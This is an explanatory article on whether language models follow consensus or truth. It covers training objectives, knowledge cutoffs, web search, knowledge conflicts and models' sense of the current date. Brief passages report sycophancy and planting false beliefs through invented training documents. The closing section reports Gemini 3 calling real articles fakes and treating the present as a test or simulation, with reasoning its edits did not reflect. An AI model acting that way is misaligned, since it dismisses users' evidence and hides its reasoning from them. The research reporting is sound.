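# Whether AI models weigh consensus over truth: training memory, live search and out-of-date knowledge

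## What does a language model know, and when does its knowledge stop?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models, and people ask them factual questions much as they would consult an encyclopedia or a search engine. The answers draw on what the model absorbed in training, which stopped at a fixed date before the model's release. They also draw on the text it is given when it answers, which often includes pages from a web search. When these sources conflict, the answer may follow either one, mix them, or report the conflict. Users have reason to care which of these happens, and whether the model is responding to the evidence for a claim or to how many people, and which people, assert it.

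Suppose a politician, A, has run a country's finance ministry for six years. This morning A resigned, and at noon B took the oath. A model whose training data ends in June learned from thousands of documents that name A as minister, but today's news names B. At two o'clock a user asks the model who the finance minister is.

### Training and parametric memory

Training starts from a very large body of text: web pages, books, articles, computer code. Software first cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model itself is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. For any opening stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that does come next, then nudges the weights so that the same forecast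 would have been a little better. It repeats this across the whole body of text, always working to reduce the average penalty per token:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens, and $x_t$ for the token at position t. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a newspaper sentence begins "The finance minister," and continues with A's name, which we treat as one token although a name can span several. If the model gave A's name a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. After training on enough such sentences, the model readily produces A's name.

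Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights (also called parameters) alone, with no document in its context. A model can recite some passages that appeared many times in its training data, but unlike an archive, its weights hold no separate record of which document supplied A's name or when that document was written.

At this stage the model continues text fluently but isn't much use as an assistant. It might follow a question with five more instead of answering it. Developers therefore add post-training, a round of training on example conversations and on ratings of the model's answers. Post-training affects whether the model answers or refuses, how confident it sounds, and when it looks something up. It can also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with a claim because the user made it.

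Sycophancy makes it hard to tell what a model has in parametric memory, because a model asked "Is B the finance minister?" may say yes simply because the question suggested it. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) needed to establish what several models held before contradicting them. It counted a fact as part of a model's memory only if the model gave the same answer to every rewording of the question and also rejected the conflicting alternatives. By this standard, a model that names A under one phrasing and wavers under another does not firmly hold either answer. The paper accepts that the filter reduces sycophancy without eliminating it, and treats the facts that pass as a conservative lower bound on what the model holds.

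### The context and web search

The context is the text that a model receives when it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a limit of 922,000 input tokens, which is close to 700,000 words at the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token. Reading the context does not change the model's weights. If one user tells the model that B is now minister, the model still has A in memory when the next user arrives.

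Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and placing them in the context before the model answers. In the finance minister example, it works roughly as follows.

1. The user's question enters the context.
2. The model produces either an answer or a request to search. Some products search every time, while others leave the choice to the model.
3. If it searches, the model writes a query. "New finance minister today" will probably turn up the morning's news. "Finance minister biography" may well lead to a profile of A.
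4. A search engine returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts.
5. The software around the model opens some of those pages and copies text from them into the context.
6. The model writes its answer token by token. The weights and the retrieved pages both affect every prediction.

Search is a separate component, and a model can run without it. OpenAI lists web search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, and Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can switch web search off.

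A model with search can still give an out-of-date answer. A reporter for Tom's Guide asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent news and products (*Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*). Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest after Apple had announced the iPhone 18 Pro, even though search was on and it correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup. The reporter's explanation was that search can fill a gap only if the model detects that it needs to search. That is plausible, but five questions are too few to generalise from, and the article does not establish whether the old answer came from the model's weights or from an old web page.

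### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that its models may not know about anything that happened after their cutoffs. Every model is already out of date when it is released, because developers need time after the cutoff to finish training the model and test it.

Anthropic's overview lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. The details of Fable 5.2's predecessor come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Google's figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a developer's summary of a model's design and limits), and from its index of such cards, *Model cards*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier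 model, but the model's cutoff and release date below are second-hand, taken from *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. They are consistent with OpenAI's own page for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | just over 4 months |
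| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 (date of model card) | 5 months |

Where a developer states only a month, the gap is counted from the end of that month. Claude Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Claude Fable 5.1 but has the same stated cutoff, so a release date is a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge is.

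The gap also widens for as long as a model stays in use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a January 2026 cutoff for that older model and a retirement date no earlier than 9 June 2027. Anyone using it on that day with search off will be relying on knowledge that ends more than sixteen months earlier.

A model's knowledge of a subject often stops before its stated cutoff because the training data contains little about recent events. The date when that knowledge actually stops is the model's effective cutoff for the subject. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, fourteen months before its stated cutoff.

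### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's memory and its context, between documents in the context, or within the memory. Sun and colleagues take this division and its technical names from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues.

In a context–memory conflict, text in the model's context contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, a commuter pastes in this month's bus timetable, which shows a fare of three euros, but the model learned from older pages that the fare is two. The minister's case becomes a context–memory conflict once a news report about B enters the context.

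In an inter-context conflict, the documents contradict one another. For example, a search for a museum's opening hours might return the museum's own page, which lists a closing time of five, and a travel guide that lists six. On the afternoon after B's oath, a search might return a news report naming B and an outdated ministry page.

An intra-memory conflict can occur without any document. For example, a model might give one birth year for a composer when asked directly and a different year when asked for a short biography. Both answers come from the same weights, and which one the model gives depends on the wording of the request.

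Whether a model should rely on its training memory or on the text it is given depends on the task. Sun and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mostly tested models with questions about a supplied passage, and so assumed that the model should follow the passage. That is right when a user pastes in a political novel and asks who the finance minister is in chapter three. But a user who pastes in a suspicious press release and asks whether anything in it is false needs the model to check it against something outside the press release.

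### Truth, evidence, consensus and authority

Asking whether a model prefers consensus to truth conflates several things that the minister's case separates. At two o'clock, B holds the office because B was appointed at noon, and this would be true even if no newspaper had yet reported it.

Evidence that B holds the office is anything we would expect to find if B held it and would not expect to find otherwise, such as the signed notice of appointment or footage of the oath. Evidence varies in strength, and a photograph of B walking into the ministry is weak evidence because people visit ministries for many reasons.

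Consensus can mean the view held by most sources or the view held by most qualified experts. At two o'clock, thousands of web pages still name A as the holder of the post and perhaps a dozen name B, but the country's constitutional lawyers will name B as soon as they have read the notice. A model could follow one kind of consensus and go against the other.

Authority is the standing of whoever makes the claim. The ministry's website has a lot of authority, but this afternoon it may still show A's portrait. Authority is a sound reason for trust when it rests on a track record, meaning how often the source's earlier claims proved right. An authority cue, such as "verified" or a job title, is wording that anyone can type and that signals a trustworthy source without adding evidence.

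Consensus is usually good evidence of truth. People who look into a question separately tend to make different mistakes, while those who get it right all reach the same answer, so wide agreement is more likely to form around a truth than around any particular falsehood. Expert agreement is stronger evidence when experts can gain a reputation by showing that their colleagues are wrong, because the agreed view has survived their attempts to refute it. A reader who cannot check a claim firsthand often has little else to go on. A language model is in much the same position during training, when it has only texts and no way to check their claims against the world.

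Agreement between sources misleads when it is out of date. Every page that names A may have been accurate when it was written. But even many careful, independent pages can't show what happened at noon if they were all written before then. Expert consensus can also go out of date, usually more slowly, when a new result appears that textbooks don't yet include.

Agreement also misleads when it rests on one shared error. Suppose that a news agency confuses B with a cousin, C, and forty newspapers reprint the agency's report within the hour. A reader now finds forty pages naming C, all based on one reporter's work. Sources are independent when their reports do not derive from one another or from a shared origin, so the forty newspapers count as a single source. Experts can share an error in the same way if they all learned a figure from the same faulty measurement. A reader who checked the dates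 on the pages would see that the agreement about A is out of date, and one who checked the agency's credit line would see that the agreement about C is copied. A reader who only counted pages would favour A over B by thousands to a dozen, and C over B by forty to a dozen.

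## Does training teach a model what is true or what is often said?

Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. The penalty described above depends only on the probability the model gave to the words that came next, so a model that accurately predicts a popular error does well.

### Why the objective rewards frequency

Take a question with two rival answers, A and B (no longer the two ministers), and suppose that a share p of the training texts on the subject give A. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average penalty is

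$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, is zero only where q equals p. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the forecast matches the share of texts that say A, whether or not A is true. When 80% of the texts say A, the average penalty is 0.50 for a forecast of 80% and 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. It is 0.93 for a forecast of 99%, because each text that says B then carries a penalty of 4.6.

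Texts also contain clues about where they appeared. Suppose A is a common belief about diet and B is what nutrition researchers have found. Of 100 texts, 80 are popular pages and 20 are journal pages.

| Setting | Texts that say A | Texts that say B | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pages | 76 | 4 | A, 95% |
| Journal pages | 4 | 16 | B, 80% |
| All texts | 80 | 20 | A, 80% |

A model that ignores the setting can do no better than give A a probability of 80%, for an average penalty of 0.50. A model that recognises the setting has an average penalty of only 0.26, so training pushes it to learn the difference. The same weights will then favour A after a chatty question and B after text that reads like a journal abstract, and it is hard to say which one the model "believes".

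The answer also depends on how the software picks words from the forecast. If it draws at random, a question with no clue about the setting gets A 80% of the time. Developers can exaggerate the differences between probabilities by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of one half, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises A from 80% to 94%. At zero, it always picks the likeliest answer, so A appears every time, even though it had only an 80% majority in the data.

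*Transcendence* (2024) treats low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts whose work a model learned from, and shows that the vote can outperform every one of them. This works when the experts make different mistakes. If 40 texts give the right answer and the other 60 are split evenly among twelve wrong answers, the right answer is the most likely, even though most of the texts are wrong. But if all 60 give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote every time.

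### Popular falsehoods and rare facts

Early language models often repeated popular misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, while a person with internet access answered 94% truthfully. Evasions such as "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

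That score was low partly because Lin and colleagues threw out many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. But another family of models, which wasn't used to select the questions, also got worse with size. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Imitation explains this pattern well, since larger models reproduce their training data more faithfully, including myths. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which collects tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the result as unwanted imitation.

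Those models were mostly raw text predictors, which few people now use as assistants. Lin and colleagues thought that human feedback and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more selective set of texts) were more promising than increasing model size alone. Developers now routinely use both in post-training.

Facts that few texts mention cause a different kind of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, cites two earlier results. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that how often a fact appears in the training data predicts how accurately a model states it. Kalai and Vempala argued in 2024 that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, at a rate that depends on its training data. Suppose a single web page gives a village doctor's year of birth and the model hasn't retained it. A well-calibrated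 model would spread its probability over perhaps forty plausible years, so whichever year it picks will probably be wrong. Current assistants can avoid this error by declining to answer or by searching, if post-training has taught them when to do so.

### Learning from contradictory data

If training only copied frequencies, a model that saw a right and a wrong answer equally often would give each half the probability. Krestnikov tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with correct working and once with an error. In one set of texts the errors were random, while in another a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

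When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59% of the probability, a modest advantage over the 50% that copying would produce. Smaller models showed no such advantage on the same texts. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size, and the model favoured whichever answer was more frequent. It favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when that rule outnumbered the truth by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

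The model's 59% is well below the 87% it scored on the usual test, which compares the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. But a model that merely copies frequencies can also pass that test. If half the texts are right and the other half are split evenly among ten errors, the correct answer has a probability of 50% and each error has 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have generated, and withdrew an earlier claim that the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly models filter it out.

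The result depended on whether the model could predict the error. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell to about 44% when the errors followed a pattern that the model could work out from the digits in the problem. The correct answer did better against one false rule, which affected only the first multiplication, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. These are small models trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Still, the results suggest that training protects models somewhat against scattered mistakes but very little against a misconception that everyone states in the same way.

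True statements may have another advantage because they tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a text which calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model predicts the next claim better if it can tell what kind of text it is reading, so training rewards it for doing so. They trained a very small model on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The model first memorised the facts, then later developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones and adjusted its confidence in the second statement. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) similarly proposes that a model groups writers with shared features into personas and treats some as more truthful than others.

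But "truth" in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues means the answer that the training data usually gives. If that answer were false, the signal would still mark it as true. Their evidence from real text is also weak. They took news articles in which annotators had labelled events, and found that two "certainly false" events shared an article about twice as often as chance would predict. Such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so if an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled "certainly false".

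### Learning which sources to trust

In the diet example, a model gains by recognising a journal page. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model would also learn more from a source that had proved reliable. They gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model on definitions ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition opened with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Definitions marked with the first string always agreed with the answers, while those marked with the second never did. The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached. Afterwards, it correctly answered more questions about the new aliases whose definitions carried the reliable string.

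So ordinary training can make a model sensitive to a source's track record. The effect was small, though stronger in larger models, and the data was artificial. The effect disappeared when the strings no longer predicted which definitions were right. Here, a definition was right if it agreed with the rest of the training data, because the model had nothing else to check it against.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, showed that a model's preference for one style of source can depend on how often other texts agree with it. They invented 1,000 people, wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles, and trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on those texts. The model favoured the newspaper-style version over the novel-style version in 64% of comparisons, and well-spelled text over badly spelled text in about 60%. The preference for newspaper style vanished when the researchers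 added texts that supported both styles equally, and reversed when the added texts supported the novel-style versions by nine to one. The model seems to have favoured newspaper style because other texts tended to agree with it, which is still a form of following the majority.

A larger model was much less sensitive to sources. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, fictional ones or none at all. Clear repetition of the claim and consistency between documents mattered much more. Credentials may have counted for so little because every document supported the same claim, so the model had no rival source to compare the documents with. Repetition evidently did not erase what the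 model had already learned about physics, though. After training on documents in which gravity followed an inverse cube law, it used the false law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

### What post-training adds

By the end of this first stage, a model has learned both popular and expert answers, and cues for when to expect each. Post-training changes which it gives by default. If the example answers read like a careful reference work, the model should lean towards B in the diet question even when the user asks casually. Post-training also teaches the model how far to rely on documents in its context.

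Training on human ratings teaches a model to give answers that raters judge to be right. A rater with a few minutes and a search engine can compare an answer with an encyclopedia entry but can seldom verify the entry itself. So a correct answer that differs from the accepted view will look like a mistake, and the model learns not to give it.

Reference answers have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues say their standard of truth is similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. An outside researcher who checked 100 of their questions disagreed with the reference answer on 7. Another outsider answered 250 questions at a suggested two minutes each, and 6% of those answers counted as false. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders made some of the mistakes, and they may well be right. They also trained a version of GPT-3 to imitate their own ratings, and it matched them at least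 90% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training. A developer who uses a judge like this in post-training passes on any errors in the reference answers along with the corrections.

Training that favors accepted views makes models more accurate on most questions, because those views are usually right. It makes them less accurate where expert opinion has changed or is mistaken. Ratings can also encourage sycophancy if raters like answers that agree with them. When a user doubts something that nearly all experts accept, sycophancy pushes the model to agree with the user, while the preference for accepted views pushes it to disagree.

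### Holding to scientific consensus when a user doubts it

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models retreat in that situation on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, topics on which the great majority of qualified experts agree. The test used three small, open, post-trained models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Because the experts are right on all three topics, the test can't show whether a model follows the evidence or repeats the accepted view.

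In each prompt, the user either asked a factual question or asserted a common myth. Cheon wrote every item in five wordings and added a remark that was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned remark was a control for models that react to any sign of engagement, not just to scepticism. Cheon also varied whether the question leaned towards scepticism, towards alarm or neither way. The paper reports 135,000 responses, but its breakdown (three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500.

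A judge first scored the answers from 0 to 3 on how closely they matched the consensus and on false balance (presenting a settled question as an open debate). Nearly all the answers scored close to the best mark, regardless of the user's remark. GPT-3 did much worse in 2021, although on different questions. Cheon then counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or suggested a debate, and on this finer measure the models followed three policies.

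Llama showed what Cheon calls reactive assertion. On climate, its rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled in response to strong scepticism, from 0.066 to 0.185. A judge who compared pairs of answers found the reply to the sceptic more assertive than the neutral one in 63.6% of cases, so the change was more than stylistic. Qwen showed surface hedging, softening its tone without changing its position. Mistral hardly changed, which Cheon calls non-response. The concerned remark barely affected any of the three models, and none of them shifted to false balance.

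To explain the difference, Cheon trained linear probes to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. Linear probes are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. The table gives the results for climate, and its two columns of changes use different scales.

| Model | Change in assertive phrases, one exchange | Best probe accuracy | Change in assertiveness over five turns |
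|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | 100% | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.054 | 100% | −0.22 |
| Mistral | +0.002 | 72% | +0.17 |

Cheon interprets Qwen as detecting the user's doubt and keeping its answer anyway, and Mistral as keeping its answer only because it largely fails to detect the doubt. Cheon calls the first kind of robustness active and the second accidental, and argues that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish them.

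This is logically sound, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons, but these models behaved differently. Cheon identified the three policies from counts of phrases in the answers, and the models looked alike only on the coarse scores from 0 to 3. They differed more in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Mistral became more assertive and Qwen conceded the most. Llama's average changed little, but it stated facts less firmly (−0.38) and rebutted myths more firmly (+0.50). Cheon acknowledges that these figures come from a modest number of items.

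Probe scores also predicted poorly which model would hold its position. Qwen had a perfect score, but its position weakened the most over five turns. A sceptical user made Llama, which also had a perfect score, rebut climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths less firmly. The best evidence for Cheon's view is that Qwen reacted to scepticism about vaccines much as it did to scepticism about climate.

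The data also don't establish that Mistral fails to register the doubt. The probe's 72% accuracy is well above chance, and the margins of error correspond to only about fifty test items per model. A more flexible classifier scored only 46%, but such classifiers often do badly with so few examples. The perfect scores for Llama and Qwen may mean only that their internal activity preserves the prompt's sceptical wording, not that the models understand it. Cheon also copied Llama's internal activity from a neutral prompt into its processing of a sceptical one. This restored the neutral behaviour in half of the items, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Cheon's account of the mechanism is therefore still a hypothesis. For developers who want to know whether a model will stand by a well-supported answer, longer conversations on several subjects were more informative here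 than the probes.

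## Does a model know what date it is?

A language model has no clock. Its weights don't change as time passes and its computation doesn't use the time, so the same question with the same context gets the same probabilities in March as in November. The computers that run the model do keep time, so a developer can have the surrounding software write today's date into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context.

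Without that line, the model has to infer the date from other clues in the context or from its training. The simplest guess, that the present is when the training data stops, is almost always wrong. If a model comes out five months after its cutoff and people use it evenly over the following year, the average question reaches it eleven months after the cutoff. A model with no other clues would do better to assume that about a year has passed and that there have been events it has never read about.

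### The year a model implies and the year it states

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's notion of the present in two ways. The first relies on grammar. After "In 1960 there", the next word is likely to be "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to be "will". The researchers tried a long run of years and, for each year y, compared the total probability of the past forms with that of the present and future forms. The implied year is the first one for which

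$$P(\text{was, were} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there}) < P(\text{is, are, will} \mid \text{In } y \text{ there})$$

They grouped the present tense with the future tense because "In 2027 there is" could introduce an upcoming election. The second measure is the year a model states when asked, averaged over ten prompts.

In 13 base models (models without post-training), the implied year differed from the data cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was too early in eight and too late in one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, and more than half of that remaining error came from one model that was off by five years.

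The implied year seems to come directly from the training text. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models, publish their training data, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each year appeared with each tense. The data for the first stage of training implied a present of 2017 or 2020, depending on the counting method, and the data for the second stage implied 2023 or 2024. The models' implied year also moved later between the stages, from 2021 to 2023 in one model and from 2022 to 2024 in the other.

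The stated year instead comes largely from the dates in the example conversations used in post-training. Before that training, the smaller OLMo 2 model gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After it, the model said 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every number from 1000 to 9999 in the conversations, the resulting model said 2223. When they removed the examples that contained such numbers, the model still gave a consistent answer, but it was 2021. So the conversations taught the model to settle on one year even without those dates.

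### Telling a model the date

If a model's stated and implied years shared a mechanism, stating the year in the system prompt should change both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters, which they had trained on conversations whose system prompt gave the year. They told it that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The model stated the correct year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implied year matched the prompt in only 1.7%. When told that it was 1988, it said 1988 if asked, but still chose verbs as though it were 2022.

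Other methods did not reliably change both the stated and the implied year. Retraining on conversations with shifted dates always changed the stated year, but it changed the implied year only for some targets close to the original. Editing the weights directly could change either year with almost no effect on the other. The researchers also found a single direction in a larger OLMo 2 model's internal activity that controlled tense. Swapping its value between two prompts usually swapped the tense. They found no comparable, consistent mechanism for the stated year.

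The same prompt test gave mixed results on other open models.

| Model | Stated year correct | Implied year correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

The largest Qwen model did best on the implied year, but size doesn't fully explain the scores, since a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters scored 36.2%, far above those with 4 and 9 billion. The study included no closed commercial models, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

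The 1.7% figure is also a poor guide to how well a model can make the change that a real product needs. Most of the 351 target years are decades or centuries away from the training data, whereas a deployed model usually has to move forward by a year or two. In the small OLMo 2 model, the implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, but when the prompt gave the year as 2029, both years came out as 2029. The test also measures only the model's next word. Many commercial models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to compare the date in the prompt with their training cutoff. The study does establish that a model can repeat the correct year without applying it elsewhere, so asking a chatbot for the date is a poor test of whether it will treat last month's news as recent.

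### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

Even a model that handles the date perfectly will know less about the last months covered by its training data than about earlier ones, because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an event prompts 1,000 web pages in the month it happens and 100 more in every later month, in biographies, court rulings and anniversary articles. A developer who stops collecting pages at the end of June 2026 will have these totals for four equally important events.

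| Month of the event | Later months of writing | Pages in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 0 | 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 6 | 1,600 |
| June 2025 | 12 | 2,200 |
| June 2022 | 48 | 5,800 |

The shortage is worse when a new fact replaces an old one. In the earlier example, finance minister A served for six years before B took over, and B was appointed after the cutoff. If B had instead been appointed one month before the cutoff, with 100 pages a month naming A and 1,000 naming B in B's first month, the training data would contain 7,200 pages naming A and 1,000 naming B. A model that ignored the pages' dates would do best to give B a probability of 12%, even though B's appointment would be in its training data.

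The OLMo 2 data has the same imbalance. It runs to 2023, but the year that most often follows the word "In" is 2008 in the first stage and 2010 in the second. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked about 18 facts that change regularly, such as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. For 81% of prompts, the base models gave an older answer that had once been correct, and for only 4% did they give the answer that was current at the cutoff. The verb-tense test avoids much of this problem because it compares past and future forms for the same year, so the year's overall frequency matters less.

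*Dated Data* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure a model's effective cutoff by giving it successive versions of the same documents and finding the month whose version it predicted best. For RedPajama-7B, whose data ran to June 2023, that month was June 2019. According to the summary of this work in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), two causes were outdated pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and failures to remove duplicates. A page collected in 2023 may be a copy of something written in 2018, so the collection date does not reliably show when the text was written.

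Van Adrichem and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues' method misses the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, and that verb tense gives a better estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cheng and colleagues were trying to find the date a model's knowledge centres on, not the date its data ends. A model's verb tense can change at 2022 even if the version of Wikipedia it remembers best is from 2019.

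Cheng's method needs the model's probabilities, which most commercial developers withhold, but LLMLagBench needs only its answers. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news articles, then checked them by hand. They kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on a given morning, or roughly seven questions for each week from 2021 to 2025. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to find dates at which the average score fell abruptly. These are the results for four models from 2025, all since superseded.

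| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates of abrupt falls |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Asking the models for their cutoff dates was less informative. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before the date its developer stated.

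Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early fall in Claude Sonnet 4's score marks the end of one phase of training, with smaller updates afterwards, but their figures also allow another explanation. Before February 2023 the model declined 28.7% of questions and averaged 1.25 points. In the next period it declined 46.8% and averaged 0.93. If each refusal scored zero, the questions it answered averaged 1.75 in both periods, so the fall came from more refusals rather than worse answers. The model may have known fewer of the later events and recognised this, or post-training may have made it more cautious about recent ones. The loss of knowledge is clearer in GPT-OSS-120B, whose average on the questions it answered fell from 0.77 to 0.28 by the same calculation.

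Anthropic now lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the training data cutoff. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, an independent compilation, gives a reliable cutoff of January 2025 and a training data cutoff of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives June 2026 for both. Based on the page counts above, we would expect some gap unless Anthropic gave recent text extra weight in training or changed how it sets the reliable date. A test like LLMLagBench could check whether the gap has actually closed.

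An effective cutoff can affect a model's answer even when the question doesn't mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. Its answer cited older, less protective American standards without noting that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024, four months after the benchmark's estimate of the model's cutoff.

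### When a model takes the present for fiction

The best-known case of a model getting the year wrong comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. When Karpathy told the model the year was 2025, it insisted he was trying to trick it. He showed it articles and images, and it replied that they were fakes, pointing to supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and to small details in the thumbnails of an image search. When he noticed he had left the search tool off and turned it on, the model looked up the date and agreed with him.

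Karpathy thought he might have been given an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the model had a wrong date in its instructions, older text in its weights and no way to check either. Some suspicion was reasonable, since a user can forge an article. But a real page from 2025 and a forged one would look much alike to a model whose training data ended earlier, so unfamiliar content was weak evidence of forgery. The model mistakenly treated each new document as another fake, when a later date would have explained them all.

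A correct date in the prompt did not always help. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* that Gemini 3 treated her reporting as fiction while editing it. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its written reasoning the model took that date to be in the future. It also doubted that GPT-5, which had already been released, was real. The edits it returned showed no sign of this reasoning.

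Similar reports continued into 2026. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user called raoul described showing Gemini a picture of a log with a 2026 date, which Gemini attributed to a bug in the log. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 blog post, collects several examples from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but only after its reasoning raised the possibility that the news pages it had found were satire or from an alternate reality. Asked about the vice president hosting a podcast, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it, and it treated the date in the prompt as further evidence of a test. The blogger found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually, but used extra time and computation to get there.

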